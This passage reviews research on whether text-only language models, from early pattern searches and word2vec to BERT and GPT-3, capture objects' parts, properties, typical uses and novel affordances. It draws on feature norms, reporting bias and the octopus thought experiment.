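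Berland and Charniak did not use "has", which looks like the plainest way to state a part. "Kate has green eyes" states a part, but "Kate has a cat" and "Kate has a sister" have the same form and do not. These examples come from *Automatic Discovery of Part–Whole Relations* (2006), by Girju, Badulescu and Moldovan, who trained a program to tell such sentences apart. Possessives are just as ambiguous, since Mary's hand is part of her but her car, her sister and her novel are not. A program that avoided all these forms would miss many statements about parts, because "have" and the possessives, including those with "of", expressed 53% of the ones that Girju and colleagues found in a sample of 20,000 sentences.

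Their solution was to look at what kinds of things the two nouns name. They trained the program on 29,134 part statements and 27,963 examples that did not state parts. The program first replaced each noun with a very broad WordNet category. Wherever the same two categories covered both parts and non-parts, it moved to narrower ones until it could separate them. A rule learned this way might accept "X has Y" when X is a piece of furniture, and reject it when X is a person and Y is an animal. On new newspaper text, 81% of the phrases the program accepted did state parts (its precision), and it found 76% of the part statements in the text (its recall).

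The 81% is a percentage of phrases, while Berland and Charniak's 55% is a percentage of words in a ranked list, so the two are not directly comparable. The program also depended on WordNet for the information that a cat is an animal, so the 81% is not a result for text alone. But HAL had already placed words for similar things close together using only text, so a program might get rough categories that way. Girju and colleagues also did not check whether statements were true, so their program could accept a sentence that made wood part of a sandwich.

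### Searching text for uses

The same approach can find typical uses, as in "A hammer is used for driving nails" or the shorter "a tool for driving nails". The linguist James Pustejovsky argued in the 1990s that a noun's meaning includes the purpose, or "telic role", of the thing it names. This would explain why people know what a "good knife" does well, and why "she began the book" suggests reading or writing rather than wrapping. If the noun already conveys the purpose, people also have a reason to leave it out. Leaving out "for" as well can make a phrase ambiguous. A "linen bag", another of Girju and colleagues' examples, may be a bag for linen or a bag made of it.

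Verbs can also indicate what people can do with an object. Kirk (2014), in *Towards Learning Object Affordance Priors from Technical Texts*, proposed collecting subjects, verbs and objects from technical writing to give robot assistants a first estimate of what they can do with things. From "a robot builds a desk", the program would infer that robots can build and that desks can be built. Kirk did not test the proposal, but the inference is mostly sound, because anything someone has actually done with an object must have been possible. It can fail with figures of speech, which is why Kirk preferred technical texts, though even these contain some.

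However, the absence of a verb from text about an object doesn't show that the object can't be used that way. A search for what people do with hammers might never return lifting a hot bucket. Similarly, Glenberg and Mehta expected past mentions of credit cards to be little help with a new use for one.

### What people list and what programs find

To see what a program misses, researchers need a list of what it should have found, which feature norms provide. The psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published a large set in 2005, covering 541 living and non-living things. About 725 students at North American universities took part, and 30 of them wrote down properties for each noun. For "car", 19 of the 30 listed transport as its use, 19 listed wheels and 13 listed an engine. The other 17 presumably knew that cars have engines, so norms record what comes to mind when someone asks about a thing,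 which is less than what people know about it.

In *Concepts and properties in word spaces* (2008), Baroni and Lenci compared these norms with the output of two programs for 44 of the nouns, including "hammer". One program, SVD, was named after the compression step it shares with LSA. It counted the words within five words of each noun and compressed the counts to 125 dimensions. Baroni and Lenci treated each noun's ten nearest neighbours as its properties. SVD was a good model of its kind, scoring about 91% on the synonym test on which LSA had scored 64%.

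The other program, StruDEL, accepted a word only if certain kinds of wording linked it to the noun, such as a preposition, a verb or a possessive. It then ranked the accepted words by how many different wordings made the link, ignoring how often each wording occurred. "Year of the tiger" was far more common in the text than any phrase linking tigers with tails, but it is a fixed expression, and people don't reword it as "tigers have years". Tails were linked to tigers in several ways, such as "the tail of the tiger", "tigers have tails" and "tigers with tails", which is better evidence that tigers have tails.

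Baroni and Lenci found that the programs shared at most 21% of their properties with the human lists. Some of the mismatch was only in wording, since a helicopter might be "noisy" in one list and "loud" in another. So they sorted the properties by kind, first mixing the lists together so that their expectations about each program would not influence the sorting. Each list had roughly 440 properties, and the table gives the counts for seven of the kinds.

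| Kind of property | Example | Norms | SVD | StruDEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the same category | cat, for "dog" | 3 | 112 | 13 |
| Associated object | bowl, for "spoon" | 8 | 147 | 43 |
| Function | cut, for "scissors" | 70 | 20 | 61 |
| Action that people do to it | eat, for "banana" | 5 | 26 | 93 |
| External part | wheel, for "truck" | 97 | 13 | 16 |
| Surface property | yellow, for "banana" | 57 | 7 | 9 |
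| Material | glass, for "bottle" | 24 | 1 | 1 |

Well over half of what SVD returned was another member of the category or an associated object. Its nearest neighbours for "car" were "van", "driver", "vehicle", "park" and "motorist". This is typical of cosine similarity, which gives high scores to words that occur in similar contexts. StruDEL's results were spread more evenly and came close to people's on functions. For tools, functions stood out in both StruDEL's list and the norms, but not in SVD's. However, StruDEL found hardly more parts than SVD did, and almost no materials.

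Berland and Charniak had already found wheels, brakes and windshields in newspapers, using wordings of a kind that StruDEL also searched for, so the low count of parts in the table doesn't mean that text contains little about them. StruDEL ranked every kind of property in a single list, and Baroni and Lenci looked only at the top ten, so verbs such as "drive" and "park" could push parts out of the top ten. The low count shows that text links cars more strongly with driving than with wheels, but a program looking specifically for wheels might still find them.

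The two programs also used different text. SVD used the British National Corpus, a collection of British English, and StruDEL used web pages. This probably did not put SVD at a disadvantage, because it had done worse on the web pages in earlier trials. The method seems to have mattered more than the text. StruDEL's mix of property types was closer to the mix in the norms, which came from people, than to SVD's. On a statistical measure of the difference between two mixes, where 0 would mean no difference, StruDEL was 208 from the norms and 261 from SVD, and SVD was 431 from the norms.

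Baroni, Murphy and colleagues reported in a fuller account, *Strudel* (2010), that the method did better than comparable programs at discovering properties, sorting them by kind and grouping things into categories.

### The case that language repeats perception

People go to the beach in summer and talk about it, so the words "beach" and "summer" occur together. The psychologist Max Louwerse has argued from patterns like this that language encodes many of the relations people perceive. On this view, a text-only model would get secondhand much of the information that a child gets by looking and touching.

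Riordan and Jones (2011), in *Redundancy in Perceptual and Linguistic Experience*, tested how much the information in perception and language overlaps. They compared how well nine distributional models and three feature-based models grouped words into categories. Several of the distributional models did about as well as the feature-based ones. When trained on speech to children, these distributional models also did as well as representations of children's word knowledge based on features of sensing and moving. Riordan and Jones concluded that much of the information needed to form categories is available in both perception and language. Because the two types of model relied on different cues, they thought researchers should study how people combine the two sources instead of treating them as alternatives.

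This is good evidence about categories, but grouping is the task that suits distributional models best. In Baroni and Lenci's study, SVD returned many category members but very few parts or surface properties. A model can group hammers with chisels without any information about which end of a hammer is heavy. The success with speech to children may also be partly because adults tell toddlers things they would seldom write for one another, such as that the ball is round or the soup is hot.

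Another of Baroni and Lenci's comparisons gives the redundancy argument some support. They used a second set of human descriptions, from the ESP Game, an online game in which two strangers saw the same picture and scored points by typing the same word. The distance from these labels was 144 to the norms, 140 to SVD and 143 to StruDEL. The labels should have been much closer to the norms if the norms reflected perception and the two programs reflected only language. Perhaps people who write norms draw on familiar phrases as well as memories of the object. But these distances compare only the mix of property kinds, and Baroni and Lenci had first removed the 30% of labels that were not typical of the object, such as "sky" for "elephant". The labels also included 40 external parts and 30 surface properties, far more surface properties than either program found.

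People can also perceive differences that common words don't mark. The Japanese word "ashi" covers both the foot and the leg, and common colour words name only some of the shades that people can tell apart. A model can't learn a distinction that words don't mark, however much text it has, unless people describe the difference in some other way.

### What people leave unsaid

Text also gives a distorted picture of how common things are. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this with counts from about a trillion words of web pages. "Head" followed "his", "her", "my" or "your" almost 19 million times, and "gallbladder" did so about 17,000 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" occurred about four times as often as "breathed". Motorcycles in the United States in 2006 were about 650 times as likely to crash per mile travelled as planes,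 but the web pages mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for this. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people breathe and that a man has two legs, so speakers leave these facts out. The other is that people write about what interests them, which probably accounts for the plane crashes and for the rubble in Berland and Charniak's list.

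For objects, the first reason is the bigger problem. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, people are unlikely to mention that a pencil is yellow, because they expect it to be, but they may well mention that one is blue. A program that estimated pencil colours by counting phrases would therefore overestimate the share of blue pencils. The problem is milder for hair colour. The web pages mentioned brown hair about 595,000 times and red hair about 383,000 times, which correctly ranks brown as more common, but red hair is far rarer among people than these figures suggest.

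These counts show that frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in the world, but they don't show that the facts are missing from text. Seventeen thousand mentions are plenty for a program that only has to learn that people have gallbladders. The developers of KNEXT, a system that extracts general knowledge from text, added a rule for body parts. If some members of a class have a body part, the system assumes that nearly all of them do, however seldom text mentions it. Parts of manufactured objects could often be treated the same way, since a part that one hammer has is likely to be on most others. Colour is harder, because pencils and cars come in many colours and a program has to get the proportions right.

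Some facts may never appear in text. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people seldom or never state that a solid object keeps its shape, that it cannot be in two places at once, or that nobody can grab what is out of reach. They think people are born with such knowledge or acquire it before language, through physical interaction with the world. Supporters of the grounded account would largely agree.

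But people also reveal what they take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense because dropped glasses usually do break. A reader can infer a typical use of money from "I forgot the money to buy groceries", although the sentence does not contain "used for". A sentence about putting a cup in a cupboard implies that the cupboard is bigger. A search for a few fixed wordings will miss most of this evidence. A model that learns to predict words in whole sentences might pick up more of it, because it can use the "but" after "I dropped the glass" to predict what comes next only if it has some record of what normally happens to dropped glasses.

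*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi, 2020) found that language models of that time estimated the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned actions, outcomes and properties better than counts from text did. But the models also overestimated very rare ones, which made the existing distortion worse. They generalised beyond what people had written, but this did not reliably make their estimates more accurate.

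Cory Paik and colleagues collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects for *The World of an Octopus* (2021). The colours that text-only models predicted were closer to the skewed proportions in text than to these judgements. Models also trained on images did better.

Both studies are several years old and tested models that are small by 2026 standards. Learning to predict text did not correct the proportions in those models. Many later models have also trained on answers to people's questions, which changes the evidence they get. Someone who asks what colour a banana is wants the obvious answer, so the reply states what ordinary writing leaves out, much as the students did when McRae and colleagues asked them to describe a car.

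## What the neighbours of a word reveal about an object, from 2013

A search for "the handle of the cup" finds only the kind of fact its designer chose to look for. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, which needs no list of phrases to search for. It learns a vector, called an embedding, for each word by predicting which words occur near which others. GloVe, which followed in 2014, learns similar vectors from a table of how often words occur near each other. Researchers could download vectors that these programs had learned from billions of words, and several groups tested how much information about objects the vectors contain.

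### How word2vec and GloVe learn a vector

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, set out the steps of the most common version of word2vec, called skip-gram with negative sampling. The program keeps two vectors for every word, one for the word itself (v) and one for its appearances as context for other words (c). From these it estimates how likely it is that a word and a context came from real text and not from a random draw:

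P(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·c)).

Here v·c is the dot product, which multiplies each number in v by the matching number in c and adds the results. It is also the numerator of the cosine. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a dot product of 3 gives about 0.95.

When the program processes "gripped the hammer", it adjusts the vectors for "hammer" and "gripped" to raise their dot product. If it did only this, it could give every word the same long vector and classify every pair as real. So for each real pair it also draws several random contexts (Levy and Goldberg drew 15), perhaps "parliament" or "soup", and lowers their dot products with "hammer". "Mallet" is trained on many of the same contexts as "hammer", so their vectors should end up close together. Levy and Goldberg call this an intuition because they had found no formal proof.

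Word2vec also gives more weight to nearer words. With a maximum window of five, it picks a window size from one to five at random for each target word, so it always uses the adjacent word but uses the word five places away only one time in five. On average, the weights fall off in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, as they did in HAL.

GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs together. It then fits a vector w and a number b to each word so that wᵢ·wⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ is as close as possible to the logarithm of the count for words i and j. The b for each word can absorb how common that word is overall, so the dot product can end up close to the pair's PMI.

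Both programs produce one fixed vector for each spelling, so "drill" has the same vector whether it means the tool or the military exercise. As with count-based vectors, the cosine between two words combines all their contexts into one number, so the nearest neighbours of "hammer" may mix substitutes such as "mallet", parts such as "handle" and things used with it such as "nail".

### How the choice of context changes the neighbours

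The mixture depends on what the program treats as context. Levy and Goldberg illustrate this with the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". A window of two words on either side of "discovers" includes "Australian", which describes the scientist, and misses "telescope". A program that first works out the grammar can record that "scientist" is the subject of "discovers", that "star" is its object, and that "with" connects "discovers" to "telescope".

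Levy and Goldberg trained three sets of vectors on English Wikipedia and listed the five nearest neighbours of a few words.

| Word | Window of five | Window of two | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Gainesville, Fla, Jacksonville, Tampa, Lauderdale | Fla, Alabama, Gainesville, Tallahassee, Texas | Texas, Louisiana, Georgia, California, Carolina |
| Hogwarts | Dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, Malfoy, Snape | Evernight, Sunnydale, garderobe, Blandings, Collinwood | Sunnydale, Collinwood, CalArts, Greendale, Millfield |

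With wide windows, the neighbours of "Florida" are mostly places that are part of it, but with grammatical contexts they are other states. The neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, change from its own characters to other schools. The neighbours of "knife" had shifted similarly when Sahlgren narrowed the context. Levy and Goldberg also used word pairs that people had labelled as similar or merely related. Grammatical contexts were the best at ranking the similar pairs above the related ones, and the window of five was the worst.

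They call what the grammatical contexts capture "functional similarity", but "functional" here refers to a word's role in sentences, not an object's use. The contexts most strongly tied to "Batman" were "Superman" and "Spider-Man" joined to it by "and". Subjects and objects of verbs were missing from the top contexts of all the example words. In such a space, "hammer" might be close to "chisel" because people write "hammer and chisel", while the space records little about which tool strikes the other.

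McGregor and Lim (2018), in *Affordances in Grounded Language Learning*, looked at verbs directly. They took 25 nouns, five each for vehicles, clothing, tools, furniture and fruit, and sorted them into five groups by their word2vec vectors. The vehicles, clothing and fruit each formed a complete group. "Hammer" and "screwdriver" formed their own group, while "saw", "ruler" and "drill" were grouped with the furniture, presumably because "saw" is also a form of "see" and "ruler" can mean a monarch.

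They then described each noun by the verbs that took it as their object, along with those verbs' subjects and indirect objects. For "taxi", the most common verbs were "take", "drive" and "hail". Grouping the nouns by these profiles worked less well. It put "hammer" with "screwdriver" and "drill", but also with "table" and "bus", and it put "sofa" with the fruit. A noun's verbs alone are weak evidence of what kind of thing it names, since people take, buy and move almost anything.

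### Predicting properties from vectors

Researchers can train a classifier to predict properties that a word's neighbours don't directly show, such as whether a hammer has a handle. A classifier is a small program that learns from labelled examples which patterns of numbers in a word's vector go with a property. Rubinstein and colleagues did this in 2015 and found that word vectors predicted an object's category much better than its attributes.

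Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested whether the weakness was specific to perception. They took their labels from the CSLB feature norms, produced by the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain in Cambridge, which gave them 597 usable nouns. For each of 775 features that people had listed for at least five of these nouns, they trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a noun's vector by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability that the noun has the feature. They scored the predictions by F1, calculated as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when precision P and recall R are both high.

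The expected gap, a higher median score for categories and functions than for perceptual features, appeared in two of the three sets of vectors. With GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 8 to 24 percentage points. With word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news, it was 7 to 21 points. With GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, it was −1 to 16 points, and functional features scored far below perceptual ones.

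The "perceptual" category also covered very different kinds of features. The norms class "has legs" and "has an engine" as visual features, and many of the high-scoring visual features were parts like these. "Is triangular" and "is curved" scored below 50%, as did the functional feature "is carried", but "is hard" scored above 50%. For physical objects, distinguishing parts from shapes may be more useful than distinguishing perceptual features from others.

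Scores for the two larger sets of vectors were strongly correlated across features (0.83), although the sets were built from different text with different methods. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that both sets may lack the same information, or that the norms may contain errors that affect both scores, but they could not tell which. Someone who lists "is a bird" for "falcon" may not bother to add "is an animal", so a classifier that correctly predicts "is an animal" is marked wrong. Some classifiers also had only five positive examples to learn from.

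### What a classifier's score can show

A high score can also mislead. Suppose the vectors contained nothing about materials and only separated furniture from other things. A classifier trained on labelled nouns would learn that words in the furniture region usually have the label "made of wood", and would correctly apply it to "dresser". The link between furniture and wood would come from the labels. To show that the vectors encode a property, an experimenter needs to test objects of the same kind that differ in it, or very different objects that share it.

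Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tested whether word2vec vectors encode specific properties or only overall similarity. They compared classifiers with a simpler method, which averaged the vectors of the known examples of a property and accepted the words nearest to the average. If the simpler method does well, overall similarity may be enough to explain the result, but if only the classifiers do well, the vectors may encode the property more specifically. They also added checked negative examples to the CSLB norms, partly from crowd workers, so that an unlisted property no longer counted as absent.

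The table gives F1 scores for six properties. The "Always yes" column shows the score for accepting every word, which follows from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Words with it / without it | Always yes | Nearest to the average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | .31 | .90 | .96 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | .38 | .14 | .84 |
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | .82 | .29 | .98 |
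| Dangerous | 177 / 104 | .77 | .58 | .88 |
| Yellow | 24 / 68 | .41 | .19 | .47 |
| Red | 29 / 80 | .42 | .36 | .51 |

The large gap for cooking is misleading, because the crude method is a poor comparison when accepting every word would have scored .82. The .84 for wood is also suspect. Many of the negative examples were animals and food, so a classifier could get most of the answers right by separating them from furniture, and Sommerauer and Fokkens think it probably did. For the two colours, logistic regression scored only slightly better than accepting everything. A small neural network did better on yellow, scoring .64, but the estimate is rough because there were only 24 yellow things.

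The best evidence that the classifiers learned more than broad categories comes from individual cases. For wheels, the crude method already scored .90, so being a vehicle explains most of the result. But unlike the crude method, the classifiers rejected "sled" and "skidoo" while accepting "unicycle", "carriage" and "train". They also classed a rhinoceros as dangerous and a giraffe and a zebra as harmless, and the neural network classed "screwdriver" and "imitation pistol" as not dangerous.

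Sommerauer and Fokkens had expected this pattern. They reasoned that properties that affect how a thing interacts with the world leave many traces in text, while the colour of most things hardly matters to what happens to them. Wheels, for example, change where a vehicle goes and what people write about it. Weight fits this explanation less well. It affects almost everything people do with a hammer, yet in an earlier run on the unextended norms, the classifiers scored at most .21 for "is heavy", compared with .58 for "has a handle" and .87 for "has wheels". This may be partly because people list "heavy" for very few of the things that are heavy. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) suggests that results are also weak for features such as "is pink", "is small" and "is flat" because these features are less prominent in text, though they strongly affect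 how people judge objects.

### Directions for parts and sizes

Some researchers looked for patterns they could find without labelled objects. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If the relation between an object and its parts worked the same way, the step from "hammer" to "handle" would also lead from other objects to their parts. But a car has an engine, doors and wheels, so it is unclear where the step from "car" should lead.

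*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS, a larger and better balanced set of analogies that includes part-whole pairs. Vector arithmetic worked less well across this wider range of relations than the famous examples had suggested. But Sommerauer and Fokkens point out that vectors can encode a property without using the same direction for every kind of thing, and classifiers have found relations that the arithmetic missed. Correct answers can also mislead, because the right answer is often just the word closest to one of the words in the question. Researchers have since looked for part-whole directions inside Llama 2, a much larger language model.

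Size gave clearer results. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, drew a line through the GloVe space from "small" to "large" and measured how far along it each animal fell. They averaged the nine lines from "small", "little" and "tiny" to "large", "big" and "huge" so that the result would depend less on any two words. The estimated size of a horse is the dot product of this averaged direction with the vector for "horse". They built similar scales for danger, speed, wetness and other features.

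For each of 52 combinations, such as animals by size, they compared the scale with ratings from about 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47, with a range from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Given two items from the same category, the scale typically put them in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The median correlation fell to 0.18 when the scale used only the words for its high end, and to zero when it used only those for its low end.

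This is better evidence than a classifier's score because it avoids both problems with classifiers. The experimenters supplied six adjectives and no facts about any particular animal, and a scale that only separated animals from clothes could not have put the animals in order. But the nine categories included no tools, vehicles or furniture. Clothing was the only everyday kind of manufactured object, and Grand and colleagues had to drop its size ratings because the raters hardly agreed. They recovered size for animals and mythological creatures, but did not test whether the same line would order hammers, needles and ladders.

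### Finding actions by arithmetic

In *What can you do with a rock?*, Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) used directions between word vectors to find what can be done with an object. They took 15 verb-noun pairs, such as "drink water", "ride horse" and "open door", subtracted each noun's vector from its verb's, and averaged the differences. Adding this average to a new noun's vector should give a point near suitable verbs. For "sword", the nearest verbs included "vanquish", "duel", "unsheathe", "wield" and "behead". The verbs that occurred most often near "sword" in Wikipedia were much less informative, and included "have", "make", "use" and "be".

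The arithmetic may have contributed little to finding the verbs. The five verbs returned for "horse" were "gallop", "ride", "race", "outrun" and "horse" itself, and the first for "apple" was "apple". One would expect this if the added step were small and the program mostly returned verbs already close to the noun. "Gallop" is also something a horse does, not something a person does to it. The other verbs for "apple" included "install", "download" and "reboot", because the single vector for that spelling mostly reflected the computer company.

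Fulda and colleagues tried the method in 50 text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". A program that picked from the thousand most common verbs scored points in 12 games, and its best result was 4% of the available points. When it used the vectors to choose verbs and objects, it scored in 16 games, and its best result was 31%. This is a practical gain, though game writers mostly provide for actions that players will think of. Fulda and colleagues deliberately looked for actions that seem reasonable, not for everything physically possible, and they note that eating a pencil is possible but does not make sense. Their "affordances" are therefore mostly typical uses, and the method had little chance of finding a novel one.

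Fulda and colleagues also needed to identify which nouns named things a player can pick up, unlike sunsets or cliffs. A line from "tree" to "forest" worked reasonably well for this, but one from "small" to "big" was "utterly ineffective". This does not necessarily contradict the size scale of Grand and colleagues, because the tasks were different. Fulda and colleagues used a single pair of adjectives, on nouns of every kind, to judge whether people can handle a thing. Grand and colleagues averaged nine lines and compared things of the same kind. A typical line for a feature had a cosine of only 0.53 with the average of the others, so a single pair of adjectives is an unreliable guide.

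Instead of using arithmetic, McGregor and Lim trained a small neural network to turn a noun's word2vec vector into its profile of verbs, subjects and indirect objects. They tested it on nouns left out of the training, checking which of the 25 real profiles was closest to the prediction. The closest was the noun's own profile for 3 nouns and one from the right category for 16, where guessing would give about 1 and 5. All five fruits matched a fruit's profile, but only one piece of furniture matched a furniture profile. The vectors thus held some rough information about what people do with a kind of thing, but very little about what distinguishes its members. McGregor and Lim note that they had only mapped one set of statistics about Wikipedia to another.

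None of these methods combines two objects in a situation. In *Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling*, Loureiro and Jorge (2018) use Glenberg and Robertson's newspaper example to point out that ordinary word vectors give no sign that someone could cover their face with a newspaper. They propose describing each noun by the roles it plays with different verbs, so that a program could look for a verb that fits both nouns. That verb shows why the program links the two words, which a cosine cannot show. The method still depends on finding suitable verbs for each noun in text.

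### The same tests on later embeddings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words and gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In 2019, Forbes and colleagues tested how well it captures objects' properties and uses. Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, compared how well BERT and word2vec predict people's ratings of how bright or dark things are and how much shape matters to them. They averaged BERT's vectors for each noun over about 250 sentences and trained a small neural network to predict the ratings. As a check, they trained the same network on codes that carried no information about the words, and it could not predict the ratings.

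Word2vec accounted for 9% of the variation in brightness ratings for 42 nouns chosen because brightness matters to them, such as "charcoal" and "snow". The smaller version of BERT accounted for 25% and the larger for 59%. But on a broader set of 274 concrete nouns, including many like "chair" whose objects have no typical brightness, none of the vectors accounted for more than 2%.

Shape looked much easier to predict. On the concrete nouns, word2vec accounted for 60% of the variation and the larger BERT for 72%. Adding abstract words raised word2vec's figure to 80%, probably because the network could then do well just by distinguishing concrete words from abstract ones. However, these ratings record how relevant shape is to a word's meaning, not what the shape is. A network could predict that shape matters for "ladder" without any information about rungs. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis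 of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) tested older vectors on ratings of this type and has the same limitation.

Carter and colleagues had expected BERT to do better with a hint, so they also took its vector for "charcoal" from phrases such as "the brightness of charcoal". This did not reliably improve the results, and for shape it cut the larger model's figure from 72% to 41%. Perhaps three words are too little context, or perhaps the noun's own vector no longer contained the useful information at the final stage of processing, where they looked.

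*Where meaning lives* (2026) examines the stages one by one, both in models like BERT and in models that predict the next word. It uses 9,966 words and dozens of measures from earlier studies, including how concrete a word is and how strongly people connect it with the senses and with movement. The sample is far larger than the few hundred nouns in the feature norms, but the measures test coarser knowledge, since a rating of how strongly people connect "hammer" with touch does not distinguish the head from the handle.

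## Function and new uses in models that read whole sentences, from 2019

Glenberg and Robertson saw LSA's fixed word vectors as a main obstacle to understanding new uses of objects. Word2vec and GloVe later had the same limitation. BERT and the GPT models do not, because they are transformers, neural networks that compute a word's vector each time it appears from the words around it.

A transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word and revises it in a series of layers. In each layer, the network computes three new vectors from every word's current one: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

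aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer adds up the values of all the words, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the total to change the vector of word i. In "he covered his face with a newspaper", the vector for "newspaper" can therefore take in something from "covered" and "face". After many layers, it differs from the vector for "newspaper" in a sentence about headlines.

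An experimenter can also compare the surprisal of "newspaper" and "matchbook" in sentences that describe the same use. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, while the GPT models predict each word only from the words before it.

### From objects to actions and from actions to properties

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested whether the new models could link objects, their properties and what people do with them, such as wearing boots or lacing them up. A model might link "boots" to "wear" or to a property because many sentences contain such links. Linking an action directly to a property is harder. Anyone who reads "she plugged in her robot" knows that the robot needs power, so the writer has no reason to mention it.

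Forbes and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,024 objects in photographs. The workers judged which of 50 properties each object had and chose the actions that came to mind from a list of 504 verbs. The models received only words and had to classify each pair, such as "plug in" and "requires electricity", as compatible or not. The researchers trained every model on 64 kinds of object and tested it on 16 others. The table gives F1 scores over all decisions. The first row is for a rule that ignored the object and gave the most common answer for each property or action.

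| | Object and property | Object and action | Action and property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | .17 | .82 | .17 |
| GloVe | .57 | .86 | .29 |
| BERT | .67 | .88 | .37 |
| Human expert | .61 | .80 | .40 |

BERT scored .88 for objects and actions, only slightly above the .82 scored by the rule that ignored the object. People can pick up or remove many things, so a model can get most of these answers right without knowing anything specific about boots.

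All the models did badly on actions and properties. Forbes and colleagues emphasise a different average, with F1 computed separately for each property. On this measure the expert scored .67 and BERT scored .25, slightly below random guessing. But the expert judged only 50 test items, or about one per property, so .67 is a very rough estimate. When they pooled all the decisions, the expert was barely ahead of BERT. Some questions may have had no good answer, because the correct answers came from particular objects, and knowing that people wear something and lace it up does not reveal whether it is expensive.

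Forbes and colleagues concluded that the models "still only learn associations that are explicitly written down". They also thought that further progress would need new designs rather than more data, because BERT did no better on properties and actions that people write about often. But they were comparing words within one model, which is weak evidence about what a larger model would learn from more text.

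### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that the problem was one of principle. In their thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B answers A. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A itself.

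The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts and sends B instructions for building one, and the octopus could get by with a compliment. Later a bear appears, and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. This time the octopus has to give an answer that works. Both episodes test novel use, because they depend on what coconuts and sticks can do and not on what B used to say about them.

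Bender and Koller's main claim is that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. On this definition, such a system fails to understand language no matter what it does, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, so no test score can count against the claim.

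The story also implies that a text-only system should cope when a request resembles earlier exchanges, and fail when a useful answer depends on physical facts that nobody has described in that context. Researchers can test this prediction, but evidence against it has to come from workable uses missing from the training text, because the system should handle typical uses well anyway.

This makes the bear a poor test for a large language model. The octopus had overheard only two people, while a model may have read thousands of pages about bears and sticks. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks whether a fairly creative answer from the octopus would be unrealistic, but accepts that the octopus could not recognise a bear. A model trained on much of the web would quite likely give a sensible answer, but this would show only that the use was not new to that model. *On Degrees of Freedom* also finds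 that the octopus test, which the octopus passes until a bear appears, shares severe drawbacks with Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

A more recent reply is that text already contains some grounding. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), embeddings learned from text, images and sound have similar structures. An octopus with an embedding of images could therefore look for a transformation that aligns that embedding with the islanders' words, and then produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. But this octopus needs images to begin with, much as Harnad's cryptologist needs a first language, and A could not tell from a picture of a coconut whether the catapult will hold together.

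### The experiment of 2000, run again

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested three text-only models, BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and GPT-3, on the 18 scenarios from Glenberg and Robertson's first experiment. BERT and RoBERTa each had about 340 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words, RoBERTa on about 30 billion, and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

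In the scenario about wet feet, Erik dries them with his shirt (afforded), his glasses (nonafforded) or his towel (related). Jones and colleagues first repeated the cosine comparisons of 2000 with BERT's vectors. They then measured the object's surprisal in each model, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability. GPT-3 computes this probability only from the preceding text. For "shirt" in "He used his shirt to dry his feet", that text includes Erik's need to get dry but not the phrase "to dry his feet". So for GPT-3 they also averaged the surprisal of the object and everything after it. All the comparisons accounted for how common the object's name was.

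Both GPT-3 measures reliably separated the shirt from the glasses, but none of the measures from BERT or RoBERTa did. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for the unworkable objects (p = .003 for the object alone and .010 with the rest of the sentence). GPT-3, a text-only model, therefore captured some of the difference that LSA's cosines had missed.

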